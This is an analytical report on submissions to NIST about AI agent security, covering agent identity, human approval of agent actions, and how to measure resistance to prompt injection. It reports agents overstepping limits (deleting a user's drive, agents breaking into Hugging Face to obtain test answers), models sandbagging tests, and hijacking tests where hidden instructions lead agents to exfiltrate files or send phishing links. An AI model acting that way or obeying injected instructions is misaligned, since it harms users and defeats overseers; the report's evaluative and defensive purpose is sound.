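Anthropic told NIST that identity standards should "serve accountability, not gatekeeping". It agrees that developers should identify their agents and that website owners should be able to tell when an agent visits for a user. But it objects that infrastructure companies might use the identification to block or charge agents by default.

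Suppose two agents are looking for a hotel room. One signs its requests, while the other pretends to be an ordinary browser. The company that protects the hotel's site blocks all identified agents unless the owner objects, and the owner has never thought about agents. The signed requests are therefore blocked, while the disguised agent books the room. Developers would soon learn to hide their agents. Anthropic adds that foreign developers may not identify theirs, which would put American companies that do at a disadvantage.

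The argument depends on how well agents can disguise themselves, because hiding would bring no advantage if the protection company could spot nearly every hidden agent. Agents can imitate human visitors, so the danger is real. Anthropic gives no figures on how often websites turn away identified agents. It also has a commercial interest, because it sells a browsing agent that is more useful if every site admits it.

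Website owners have good reasons to refuse some agents or charge them. A newspaper funded by advertising earns nothing when an agent reads an article and gives its user a summary. A hotel may welcome bookings from agents but not a thousand price checks a day from agents that never book. Anthropic accepts that individual owners should decide how agents interact with their content, and objects only when an intermediary with its own commercial interests decides for them.

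That line is hard to draw in practice. Many small sites hire a company like Cloudflare because they can't judge automated traffic themselves. Anthropic names no company, but Cloudflare fits its description. In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, who can change the setting, and introduced a system that lets publishers charge crawlers for access. Crawlers collect pages in bulk, while an agent may visit one page for one person, so the same default would be harder to justify for agents. Still, an intermediary needs some default for owners who have made no choice. Blocking all agents would favor a company that collects the fees, but admitting them all would just as clearly favor Anthropic.

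It would be fairer to ask each website owner directly about crawlers and, separately, about agents that act for a customer. An identity standard could support this if it delivered the agent's identity to the website as well as to the intermediary. Anthropic asks for something similar when it calls for "clear, direct signals" to website owners.

According to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that websites need to distinguish people, authorized agents, and malicious bots. The coalition said existing bot detection is mostly built to block automation, so it has no good way to recognize an agent that has a person's permission.

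On a ticket site, for example, a conventional filter can't distinguish a fan's agent buying two concert tickets from a scalper's bot trying to buy 200. The coalition wants standards that cryptographically bind an agent to the person who authorized it, without giving the agent that person's main password. The ticket seller could then limit each person to two tickets, whether they buy them directly or through an agent.

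Such a link would make mass purchases harder, but a scalper could still pay 100 real people to authorize 100 agents. It would also reveal a lot if every site demanded it. The coalition's stronger link suits payments and other transactions, where a bank, for example, needs to know whose agent is requesting a transfer. Anthropic's proposal that websites can recognize an agent as an agent would be enough for a weather site, which doesn't need to know whose agent is checking for rain.

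### What NIST has done since

NIST had begun separate work on agent identity before most of these comments arrived. On February 5, 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example security systems from commercial products, published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents and to produce a practical guide.

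The standards under consideration included OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and the Model Context Protocol, as well as one standard for creating and cancelling accounts across many systems and another for detailed access rules. The proposed uses were office work, security analysis and software development, all inside organizations.

Booth and colleagues also ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. Another of their questions is how a system should decide whether a user may see information an agent has combined from several sources. Anthropic's example of the inferred salaries involves the same problem.

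The paper received more than 600 formal responses. On August 27, NIST published *Back to the Future*, a blog post based on those responses by two people who co-wrote the paper. They call credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" and want agents to be "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and rights, tied to the user or system that operates them. They warn against fixed API keys and long-lived tokens and recommend many of the remedies in the OpenID Foundation's filing, including narrowly scoped tokens, DPoP and transaction tokens.

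The paper also warns about agents that run on an employee's own computer under that employee's account. Such an agent has the user's full access and can impersonate the user, even if nobody entered a password for it. The paper suggests running it in a sandbox or a hardened harness.

In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines to help organizations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. The August post had promised a follow-up on principles for lasting designs, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on October 27.

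The concept paper and the August post favor the OpenID Foundation's approach within organizations, along with Okta's idea that each agent should have its own managed identity. The filings probably didn't cause this preference, since the concept paper listed the main standards a month before the foundation filed. The foundation's main request was for clear guidance that people must not share credentials with agents, and NIST's post comes close to providing it. But a company that wants to reject a vendor's product would have a stronger case with a formal guideline than with a blog post.

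Neither document adopts the foundation's trust fabric, GoDaddy's names or CNAS's attestation of model and harness. SPIFFE's companion software can verify a running program before giving it an identity. This covers part of what CNAS wants, but the software doesn't describe how the model behaves.

NIST's choice makes sense as a starting point, because an employer can register its own agents now without waiting for wider agreement. It also postpones the hardest disputes, since Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial project. NIST acknowledged in August that consumer agents are a greater challenge, because a business has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself and may not recognize it as an agent. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops ways to log in without passwords, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its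 user, but this work is at an early stage.

Even the narrower project had not started by late 2026. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the program for a November 10 talk by Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, still described the project as "planned". For now, Anthropic and the companies that protect websites will therefore have to work out without NIST what happens to an agent that identifies itself honestly.

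## How much of an agent's work people should approve

A signed log can show that a person authorized an agent, but not how closely that person checked its work. Commenters broadly agree that people should check more when more is at stake. Wallsten and Oh Lam found this advice in the filings of Docusign, ServiceNow, Intuit and Okta. Docusign, which makes software for signing contracts, gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without having to stop for a person's approval.

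Suppose an agent manages a company's contracts. It could look up renewal dates and compare prices without asking anyone, because a mistake there would do little harm. Renewing a $200 subscription might need a manager's approval, and renewing a $1 million contract might need the finance director's. But money is only one measure of the stakes. Like the Partnership on AI, the Future of Life Institute would also consider whether anyone can undo an action, along with how independently the agent works, how much authority it has and where it operates.

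Few people would object to a checkpoint before the million-dollar signature. Commenters disagree about the hundreds of smaller steps that come before it.

### The case against approving every step

Anthropic calls approval of each action an important backstop, but expects it to work less well as tasks get longer. If an agent asks permission hundreds of times in a session, its user may get used to clicking "approve" without reading, which Anthropic calls consent fatigue. Constant approval also removes much of the benefit of having an agent, since the person might as well do the task themselves.

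Anthropic would rather have people review a plan before the work starts. In Plan Mode, its coding agent, Claude Code, reads the code without changing anything, asks questions and presents a plan. The contract agent might propose a three-year renewal with the current supplier, and the manager could object before the agent contacts anyone. Anthropic acknowledges that this works only if people can read the whole plan in a reasonable time.

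Once work begins, the user should be able to see what the agent is doing and interrupt it. The agent should also pause before an action that is hard to undo. Developers can train models to pause, add a separate check, or mark a tool as destructive in the description the model reads.

Anthropic's filing doesn't discuss one weakness of plan review. The manager approves the plan before the agent reads the supplier's emails, so she can't judge any instructions hidden in them. Her approval protects the company from those instructions only if the harness then stops the agent from departing from the plan.

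### Anthropic's usage data

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) came out less than three weeks before the filing. It uses data from interactive Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish, and from individual tool calls in customers' own software. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying data, so Claude estimated how complex each task was and why people interrupted.

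The table combines figures from the study and the filing. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it stops.

| Measure | New users or simplest tasks | Experienced users or hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
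| Turns in which Claude asks for clarification | Below 8.2% | 16.4% |
| Tool calls in customers' software with some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude's clarifying questions increased faster with task difficulty than people's interruptions did. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model can partly recognize its own uncertainty.

Anthropic told NIST that experienced users' oversight "has not decreased, it has moved". New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when necessary. The company therefore wants developers to make agents easier to follow and interrupt instead of adding ever more detailed permission prompts.

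The data don't show whether any interruption prevented harm. In about 32 percent of interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have stopped serious mistakes, but Anthropic doesn't list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons for interrupting.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention. Users who approve each action can reject a bad step at the prompt, while those who approve everything automatically can only interrupt, so they may interrupt more often even if they watch less closely. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval at the time, which explains part of the difference between new and experienced users. People who kept using the product for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automatic approval from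 the beginning.

A later survey gives some reason to doubt that oversight simply shifts from approving actions to other forms. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they supervise coding agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, in 48 of 77 comparisons between a type of work and a type of action. They were no more likely to use safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access. Most developers said they watched agents and intervened when needed, but 65 percent intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task and only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

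The survey relies on developers' own accounts, and its sample does not represent all developers. It also does not report whether developers who gave agents more autonomy interrupted them more, so Anthropic could still be right that they do.

### Fifty actions, three approvals

An agent that decides for itself when to ask for approval may not ask when it should. Hayum and colleagues cite an agent that misunderstood an instruction and deleted everything on a user's hard drive without asking. Training agents to ask when they are uncertain may not prevent such mistakes, because an agent can misread an instruction and still be confident in its reading.

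Hayum and colleagues also describe an agent that takes 50 actions and presents three of them for approval, which they call "an illusion of oversight". The contract agent might show the finance director the supplier, the price and the signature page, but not the email it sent telling a cheaper bidder that the contract was no longer available. The harness's log would include that email, but she would have to look for it.

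They propose a written list of actions that always need authorization, which developers would again supply as a default. An experiment with 113 people supports that advice. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that users wrote with approval of each action and with automated review. According to Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, the users' rules blocked the least overreach. But people had also explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far, so even a good list of checkpoints is not enough if people approve every request.

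The Future of Life Institute wants a person to authorize every action that is irreversible or affects outsiders. It argues that preventing such actions is easier than reversing them. It suggests staging them first. An email, for example, could stay in the outbox until someone approves it.

This is consistent with the institute's wish for monitoring software that can stop an agent without waiting for a person, because a mistaken stop is usually easier to undo than a signed contract.

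Anthropic agrees that a pause before an irreversible action "may be worth the friction", but does not say that a person must always approve such an action. A strict rule might require few approvals, since only 0.8 percent of tool calls in customers' software appeared irreversible in Anthropic's usage study. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would ask for approval about four times.

Some agents would need approval more often. Nearly half of those tool calls came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes. A sales agent that emails customers all day would need approval all day, unless the company could approve a template and a list of recipients in advance. Somebody also has to decide which actions count as irreversible, since a deleted file can easily be restored if there is a backup.

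### Do people read the prompts?

A required approval helps only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. Once per session, the experiment replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did nothing harmful. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

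Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that it missed, so the two together would have blocked 943.

Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, and people might be more careful with their employer's database. Low stakes don't explain why testers caught fewer commands later in a session, although those who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start.

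*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of a tiring reviewer to show that more requests for approval can make an agent less safe. Anthropic's figures give a rough illustration. If an agent asks about every command in a long session, a tired user catches about 5 percent of the dangerous ones. If it asked only about commands that the checker flags, the user would see 89 percent of the dangerous ones. A user who stayed as alert as the testers were early on would reject 17 percent of those, or about 15 percent of all dangerous commands. That is three times as many as the tired user catches, but far fewer than the 89 percent that the checker would stop if it blocked everything it flagged.

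Better approval prompts could improve these odds. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so a prompt that shows only this last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

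Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each make 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
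| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, and 100 decisions with that prompt would take about 55 minutes. That is a good reason to save detailed prompts for the few actions that matter most.

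Reports of real problems suggest the same two weaknesses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts did not explain enough. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine but can do anything the script contains.

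Checking an agent's finished work does not replace checking its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61 percent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved some kinds of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. An agent that reads a password file may leave no trace in the code, so even a careful code reviewer could miss it.

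### Automatic checks become the default

When Anthropic wrote to NIST, Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and command by default. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode in which an automated checker decides whether to allow them. In August the company made it the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

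This goes further than the filing, which recommended keeping approval of individual actions where it was still useful. If the checker blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or 20 total in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The new default meets part of the Future of Life Institute's demand because the checker can block an action without waiting for a person. But the checker missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, and the institute does not accept one AI system as the main control on another.

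Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the checker. Users chose their own settings, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

The same report contains some support for plan review. Users rejected 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. People seem to think harder about plans, but they may reject a plan because they dislike its design. The higher rejection rate therefore doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

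### A fair comparison

None of these studies measured how often plan review or interruption prevents harm. An experiment could measure this by randomly assigning developers to two groups for several weeks of work on their own projects. One group would approve every action, while the other would review plans, interrupt when they liked and approve only irreversible actions. Both groups would use the same automated checker, so that any difference in harm came from how people oversaw the agent.

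The researchers would occasionally insert a dangerous action, with the harness preventing any real damage, and count how many of these actions people stopped in time. Interrupting the agent a minute after it sent an email would count as a failure. They would also record how much legitimate work each group finished, because a person could stop every dangerous action by rejecting everything.

The agent should leave some of the dangerous actions unflagged and out of its summary, to test the objection from Hayum and colleagues. If the second group still stopped at least as many dangerous actions as the first, Anthropic's approach would have much stronger support. If people in that group usually noticed a dangerous action only after it would have taken effect, developers would need to require approval for more kinds of action or rely more on automatic blocking. The experiment would also have to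 include payments and contracts, because a good result on code that anyone can restore would be weak evidence of how well people could stop an agent from wrongly signing a million-dollar contract.

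## How agent security should be measured

A company choosing between agents can't easily find out which is most secure. Suppose an airline wants an agent that answers customers and issues refunds. One vendor reports that its agent resisted 99 percent of prompt injections, and another reports 95 percent. The first agent may be safer, or its vendor may have used easier attacks. Anthropic told NIST that agent security is improving but that there is no agreed way to measure by how much. Banks and other regulated companies therefore can't judge whether the risk is acceptable for their own use.

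Commenters who disagree about identity or human approval still want better tests, though they want to measure different things. Google wants benchmarks designed for agents, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) calls for repeatable ways to measure both reliability and resistance to prompt injection. A good test would let vendors prove that their products had improved and let critics check, without forcing a company to adopt a competitor's design. NIST can act on these requests without new powers, since it wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that the responses may inform CAISI's measurement methods.

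### CAISI's hijacking tests

Work on measuring prompt injection can start from tests that the center published in January 2025, before it was called CAISI. Anthropic describes them as an important step. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains how staff tested agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. They used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Each test works like this:

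1. The agent receives an ordinary task from its user.
2. An email, file or web page that it reads during the task contains instructions for a second, harmful task.
3. The agent works with simulated tools, so it can't harm anyone.
4. If the agent completes the harmful task, the hijacking has succeeded.

CAISI added more serious harms to the framework: downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, sending all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, and emailing a personalized phishing link to everyone the user is due to meet. The testers often got the agent to do each of these.

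The strongest existing attack worked 11 percent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, so that the results would not depend on tasks the attackers had already seen. The best new attack worked 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, although nobody had designed them for those.

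Newer models resist injection much better, so the 81 percent attack success rate is a poor guide to agents on sale today. The jump from 11 percent still shows buyers that a vendor can truthfully report a low rate by testing only old attacks. Nasr and colleagues later found the same problem in tests of 12 published defenses.

An average can also hide the most important result. CAISI looked at five attack tasks, which succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. One sent a harmless email to a stranger, and another ran a malicious script. The script task succeeded often and could let an attacker do almost anything on the user's computer, so its success rate is more useful to a buyer than the average.

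### What happens when attackers try again

Most tests try each attack once, but a model can respond differently to the same text each time. When CAISI tried each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent.

If an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 1 percent of the time has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

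| Success rate per try | At least one success in 25 tries | At least one success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 10% | 93% | Over 99.9% |

The vendor whose agent resists 99 percent of injections may offer the airline little protection, because a dishonest customer can easily send 100 messages. If the airline locked an account after three suspicious messages, the customer's chance of success would fall to about 3 percent per account. The customer could open more accounts, but that takes time and may attract attention.

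Repeated attempts are not fully independent, as with the attacks on Claude Opus 4.6. If they were, an attack with a 57 percent chance of success per try would almost always succeed within 25 tries, but CAISI's average reached only 80 percent. So a tester should repeat the attacks and report the measured success rate instead of calculating it from a single try.

A much larger test shows why the number of attempts matters. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, so at least one success was likely even if the agents were hard to hijack. If only one attempt in 10,000 worked, the chance of at least one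 success against a given model would still be about 85 percent.

CAISI reports that the number of successful attacks varied sharply between models and did not consistently fall as models became more capable, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is the safest. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too, while the reverse was less likely. An attack that works on a resistant model could therefore be more useful to testers, since they can reuse it on many others.

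### Tests that resemble real use

Anthropic objects that existing benchmarks usually test a model by itself, with artificial attacks, in settings unlike those where companies use agents. The airline's agent would have its own refund rules, customer database and payment limits, all of which affect what a successful injection can do. Each realistic copy of such a system currently takes custom engineering, so companies rarely build one, and their results are hard to compare. Anthropic wants reusable environments that testers can set up quickly and attack with old and new methods. The Frontier Model Forum likewise asked NIST to consider enabling attacks on "highly realistic production environments".

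The Future of Life Institute would require a copy of the full production system, including every tool and outside connection. Testers would plant hostile instructions in each source of data the agent reads. They would give the agent conflicting orders from different people, switch off part of the system, and see what the agent does near the limits of its authority. For the airline, testers could shut down the booking database and have a customer demand a refund that company policy forbids.

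Making a test more realistic makes its results harder to compare. If an airline adapts a test to its own refund rules, it learns more about its own agent but can't compare the result with a bank's. A standard test lets the airline compare two vendors but may miss a flaw in how the airline connected the agent to its database.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate labels for the two kinds of result. Each agent a bank installs would get a profile stating how independently it works, where it may work, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. Tests would check these statements, and the profile would expire after a set period or a major change, such as a new model. A separate label would mark results from standard conditions, which banks could compare. The proposal is a working draft, but it has a practical advantage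 over a single score because an agent that failed a critical safety test could not get a profile, however well it performed on average.

Even a shared benchmark can rank agents wrongly. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, rankings change with the choice of tasks, the mix of easy and hard ones, the software that runs the agent, and the judge that scores it. A gap of a few points between two vendors may therefore be due more to the test than to the agents.

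### Reliability without an attacker

All these tests involve an attacker, but an agent can also be dangerous because it responds differently to the same request. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), five researchers give the example of an airline agent that approves three of five identical refund requests and denies the other two. They consider this a legal risk and also a security weakness, because the agent enforces the airline's rules inconsistently.

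The underlying paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), defines twelve metrics for four aspects of reliability taken from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

| Aspect | What the researchers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times | Whether the outcome, the actions and the cost stay the same |
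| Robustness | Reword requests, change data formats, make tools fail | How much of its normal accuracy the agent keeps |
| Predictability | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task | Whether its confidence matches its success |
| Safety | Have a language model check the agent's records against set rules | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious that is |

To score outcome consistency, they calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the results over all tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

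Suppose two agents each complete 60 percent of their runs, so an ordinary accuracy test would rate them equally. The first always completes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, so it scores 1. The airline can give those four kinds of request to its staff. The second succeeds in three of five runs on every task, so it scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04, and the airline can't tell which requests it will get wrong.

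Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service tasks. Reliability improved only slightly over that period, while accuracy rose much faster. Even the best models often failed to repeat a success, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models coped well with broken tools, but many did worse on reworded requests. The newest models judged their own chances of success better on average and broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

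These results come from only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and more capable models have come out since. The researchers also found that a flawed benchmark can make a good agent look bad, since an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. They dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in them.

Their safety score can obscure severe violations because it combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are, weighting minor ones at 0.25 and severe ones at 1. An agent with minor violations in 8 percent of tasks gets 1 − 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.98. An agent with severe violations in 2 percent of tasks gets the same score, although most airlines would much prefer the first. The researchers keep safety out of their overall average because an average can hide rare disasters, and a buyer should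 look at severe violations separately for the same reason.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Princeton University researchers told NIST that agents working on their own in critical infrastructure will probably need to be 99.9 to 99.999 percent reliable. That allows between one failure in 1,000 and one in 100,000. They wrote that no current agent came close, and that the last fraction of a percent would be far harder to gain than recent progress suggests.

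They do not specify whether the target applies to each step or to a whole task, and the difference is large. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, it completes a 50-step task about 61 percent of the time (0.99^50). At 99.9 percent per step, the figure is about 95 percent. To complete 99.9 percent of its 50-step tasks, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.998 percent of the time. Real agents may do better than this, because they can notice and correct mistakes.

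Such reliability is also hard to prove. To be 95 percent confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. For less than one failure in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their 165 general tasks five times under normal conditions, or 825 runs per model. Testers can detect an inconsistent agent with that many runs, but they would need far more to approve one for a power grid.

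An agent doesn't need to be as reliable when a person checks its work. According to the Princeton University researchers, an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time can be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working on its own. Checking helps only if the person notices the failures, and Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that people miss many of them.

The Princeton University researchers want companies to set minimum scores that an agent must meet before it leaves the sandbox, and to retest it when its model changes. They suggest stricter minimums for an agent that handles money than for an internal research assistant. This is more practical than one target for all agents, but someone still has to decide what each minimum should be.

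### What developers publish

Buyers who can't run such tests have to rely on what developers disclose. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. They submitted the paper to NIST with a comment.

They tried to record eight facts about safety for each agent, such as whether anyone outside the company had tested it. Of the 240 entries, 135 were empty.

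| Public information | Number of the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| No documented safeguards | 9 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| A program for reporting security flaws | 18 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers often rely on documents about the underlying model, which contain little information about the tools and permissions that determine how much damage an agent can do. Staufer and colleagues found all eight facts only for Claude Code. The airline would probably choose a business product, and 66 percent of the safety entries for that category were empty, compared with 44 percent for chat applications.

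A company with an empty entry may have run tests and kept the results private or shown them only to customers. But the researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, and only four of the 30 agents' developers sent substantive comments. Developers had published capability benchmark results for nine of the agents, so some evidently found it easier to publish favorable results about what their agents can do.

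Commenters want developers to pass on several kinds of document:

- **A list of components.** This is the AI bill of materials that the Future of Life Institute and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies want.
- **A record of changes.** The Computing Research Association, which represents more than 270 research organizations, wants documents on the origin and limits of an agent's code contributions and what they changed.
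- **Detailed test results.** In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), on NIST's draft guidance for automated benchmarks, researchers ask for results from repeated runs, the worst outcomes and full transcripts.

Transcripts are especially useful because a final score may not show how an agent reached it. For example, an airline's agent might be scored as successful for issuing the correct refund, while the transcript shows that it broke a rule by not checking the customer's identity. But developers may have to remove private data from transcripts before sharing them, and published transcripts could help attackers find weaknesses or let future models learn the test answers.

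### Who should do the testing

The Future of Life Institute wants people with no commercial interest in an agent to identify its risks. A developer can choose attacks and tasks that favor its product and report only the best results, and the jump from 11 to 81 percent shows how much the choice of attacks matters. But developers know their systems best and can test them every day. An outside assessor may come once a year and depend on the developer for access and payment.

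Hsu and colleagues would use both kinds of testing, in three levels. At the first level, a bank states what its agent can safely do and collects its own evidence. At the second, the bank tests that claim in its real environment. At the third, a qualified independent assessor runs the same tests. A bank could stop at the first level for an agent that only drafts summaries and go to the third for one that moves money. The Future of Life Institute also wants the depth of assessment to depend on an agent's independence, authority, possible impact and environment.

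Government testers could do some of the independent work. CAISI has tested several Claude models before release under a voluntary agreement, and Anthropic says the testing has materially improved them. But with its small budget, the center could hardly test every agent on the market. It could have more effect by publishing environments and attacks that others can use, as it did with its additions to AgentDojo.

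The research groups' filings also describe gaps that better benchmarks alone would not close. In *CCC and CRA Response to Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, written for the Computing Research Association, Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) wrote that agents are very hard to debug. Fuzz testing, a common way to find bugs by feeding software large amounts of strange input, works less well on an agent because the range of possible responses is so broad. Some flaws also appear only under conditions that are hard to predict. They also wrote that there is no way to audit an agent's actions. That is too strong, since a harness can log every tool call, but a log doesn't always explain why the agent acted.

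Greenstadt and colleagues want NIST to turn "human-in-the-loop" into testable practices. NIST would define who is accountable, when someone must approve an agent's work, and how to measure whether that oversight is good enough. For example, a company could plant dangerous requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did in its experiment, and count how many of the planted requests its reviewers reject.

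Georgetown's CSET also answered NIST's questions on assessment and, according to Wallsten and Oh Lam, wants NIST to extend existing frameworks. The adaptive attacks CSET cites are a good reason to keep updating the attacks in any standard test. Wallsten and Oh Lam list the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and its Institute for Assured Autonomy as answering the priority question on how to assess a particular system, but attribute no recommendation to them.

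### Whether the tests can be trusted

A well-designed test can still mislead if a model recognizes it and behaves well only during the test. The Future of Life Institute therefore rejects results that don't account for this possibility. It told NIST that models have strategically scored below their true ability on capability tests, which it takes as proof that they can recognize a test and respond to it. An agent that hid its skill at breaking into computers, for example, would seem safer than it is.

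A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, and the institute's rule goes too far when an agent fails a test. If a hidden instruction hijacks the airline's agent during a test, the agent is vulnerable whether or not the model recognized the test. A good result is harder to interpret, since the model may have been unusually careful. Testers can compare its behavior in obvious tests with its behavior in tests that closely resemble real work, which is another reason to build the realistic environments that Anthropic wants. The Future of Life Institute also recommends watching agents covertly for long periods, which would cost more and could expose customers' data.

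Agents may also cheat on tests. The Future of Life Institute wants testers to check whether a model has searched for the answers, disabled part of the test or exploited a flaw in the scoring. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to a test, so cheating can cause a security incident as well as a false score.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend benchmarks that generate new versions of their tasks, which makes it harder for an agent to look up the answers online. For the airline, that could mean changing the customers, flights and fares in every test.

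## Whether guidance should stay voluntary

NIST can recommend tests and controls for agents, but it cannot order companies to use them. The industry associations that commented want its guidance to stay voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam name nine groups that urged this, and the main banking associations asked for the same. The Future of Life Institute thinks voluntary measures will leave the government without the information it needs.

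### What the associations want

Suppose a four-person company sells dental practices an agent that reschedules appointments. A rule about design might require the company to run each practice's agent in its own virtual machine. A rule about outcomes would require only that one practice's agent can't read another practice's records, so the company could use virtual machines, separate servers or a method developed later.

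TechNet (2026), the association for the broader technology industry, wants the second kind of rule, which it calls "performance-defining guidelines". These would describe results such as preventing unauthorized tool calls, keeping actions auditable and making rollback possible. Companies could measure progress by, for example, how well an agent resists prompt injection or how quickly they notice odd behavior. TechNet would expect more of an agent that can move money than of one that schedules meetings.

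The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) also told NIST to define outcomes rather than dictate how companies build agents. It wants lawmakers to check whether existing law covers a problem and to write new laws only for gaps they can demonstrate.

The associations would also rather NIST extend its existing frameworks than create a new one. Wallsten and Oh Lam attribute this position to the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), among others. TechNet wants NIST to update the AI Risk Management Framework and the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI, so that both cover agents' permissions, memory, monitoring and logs.

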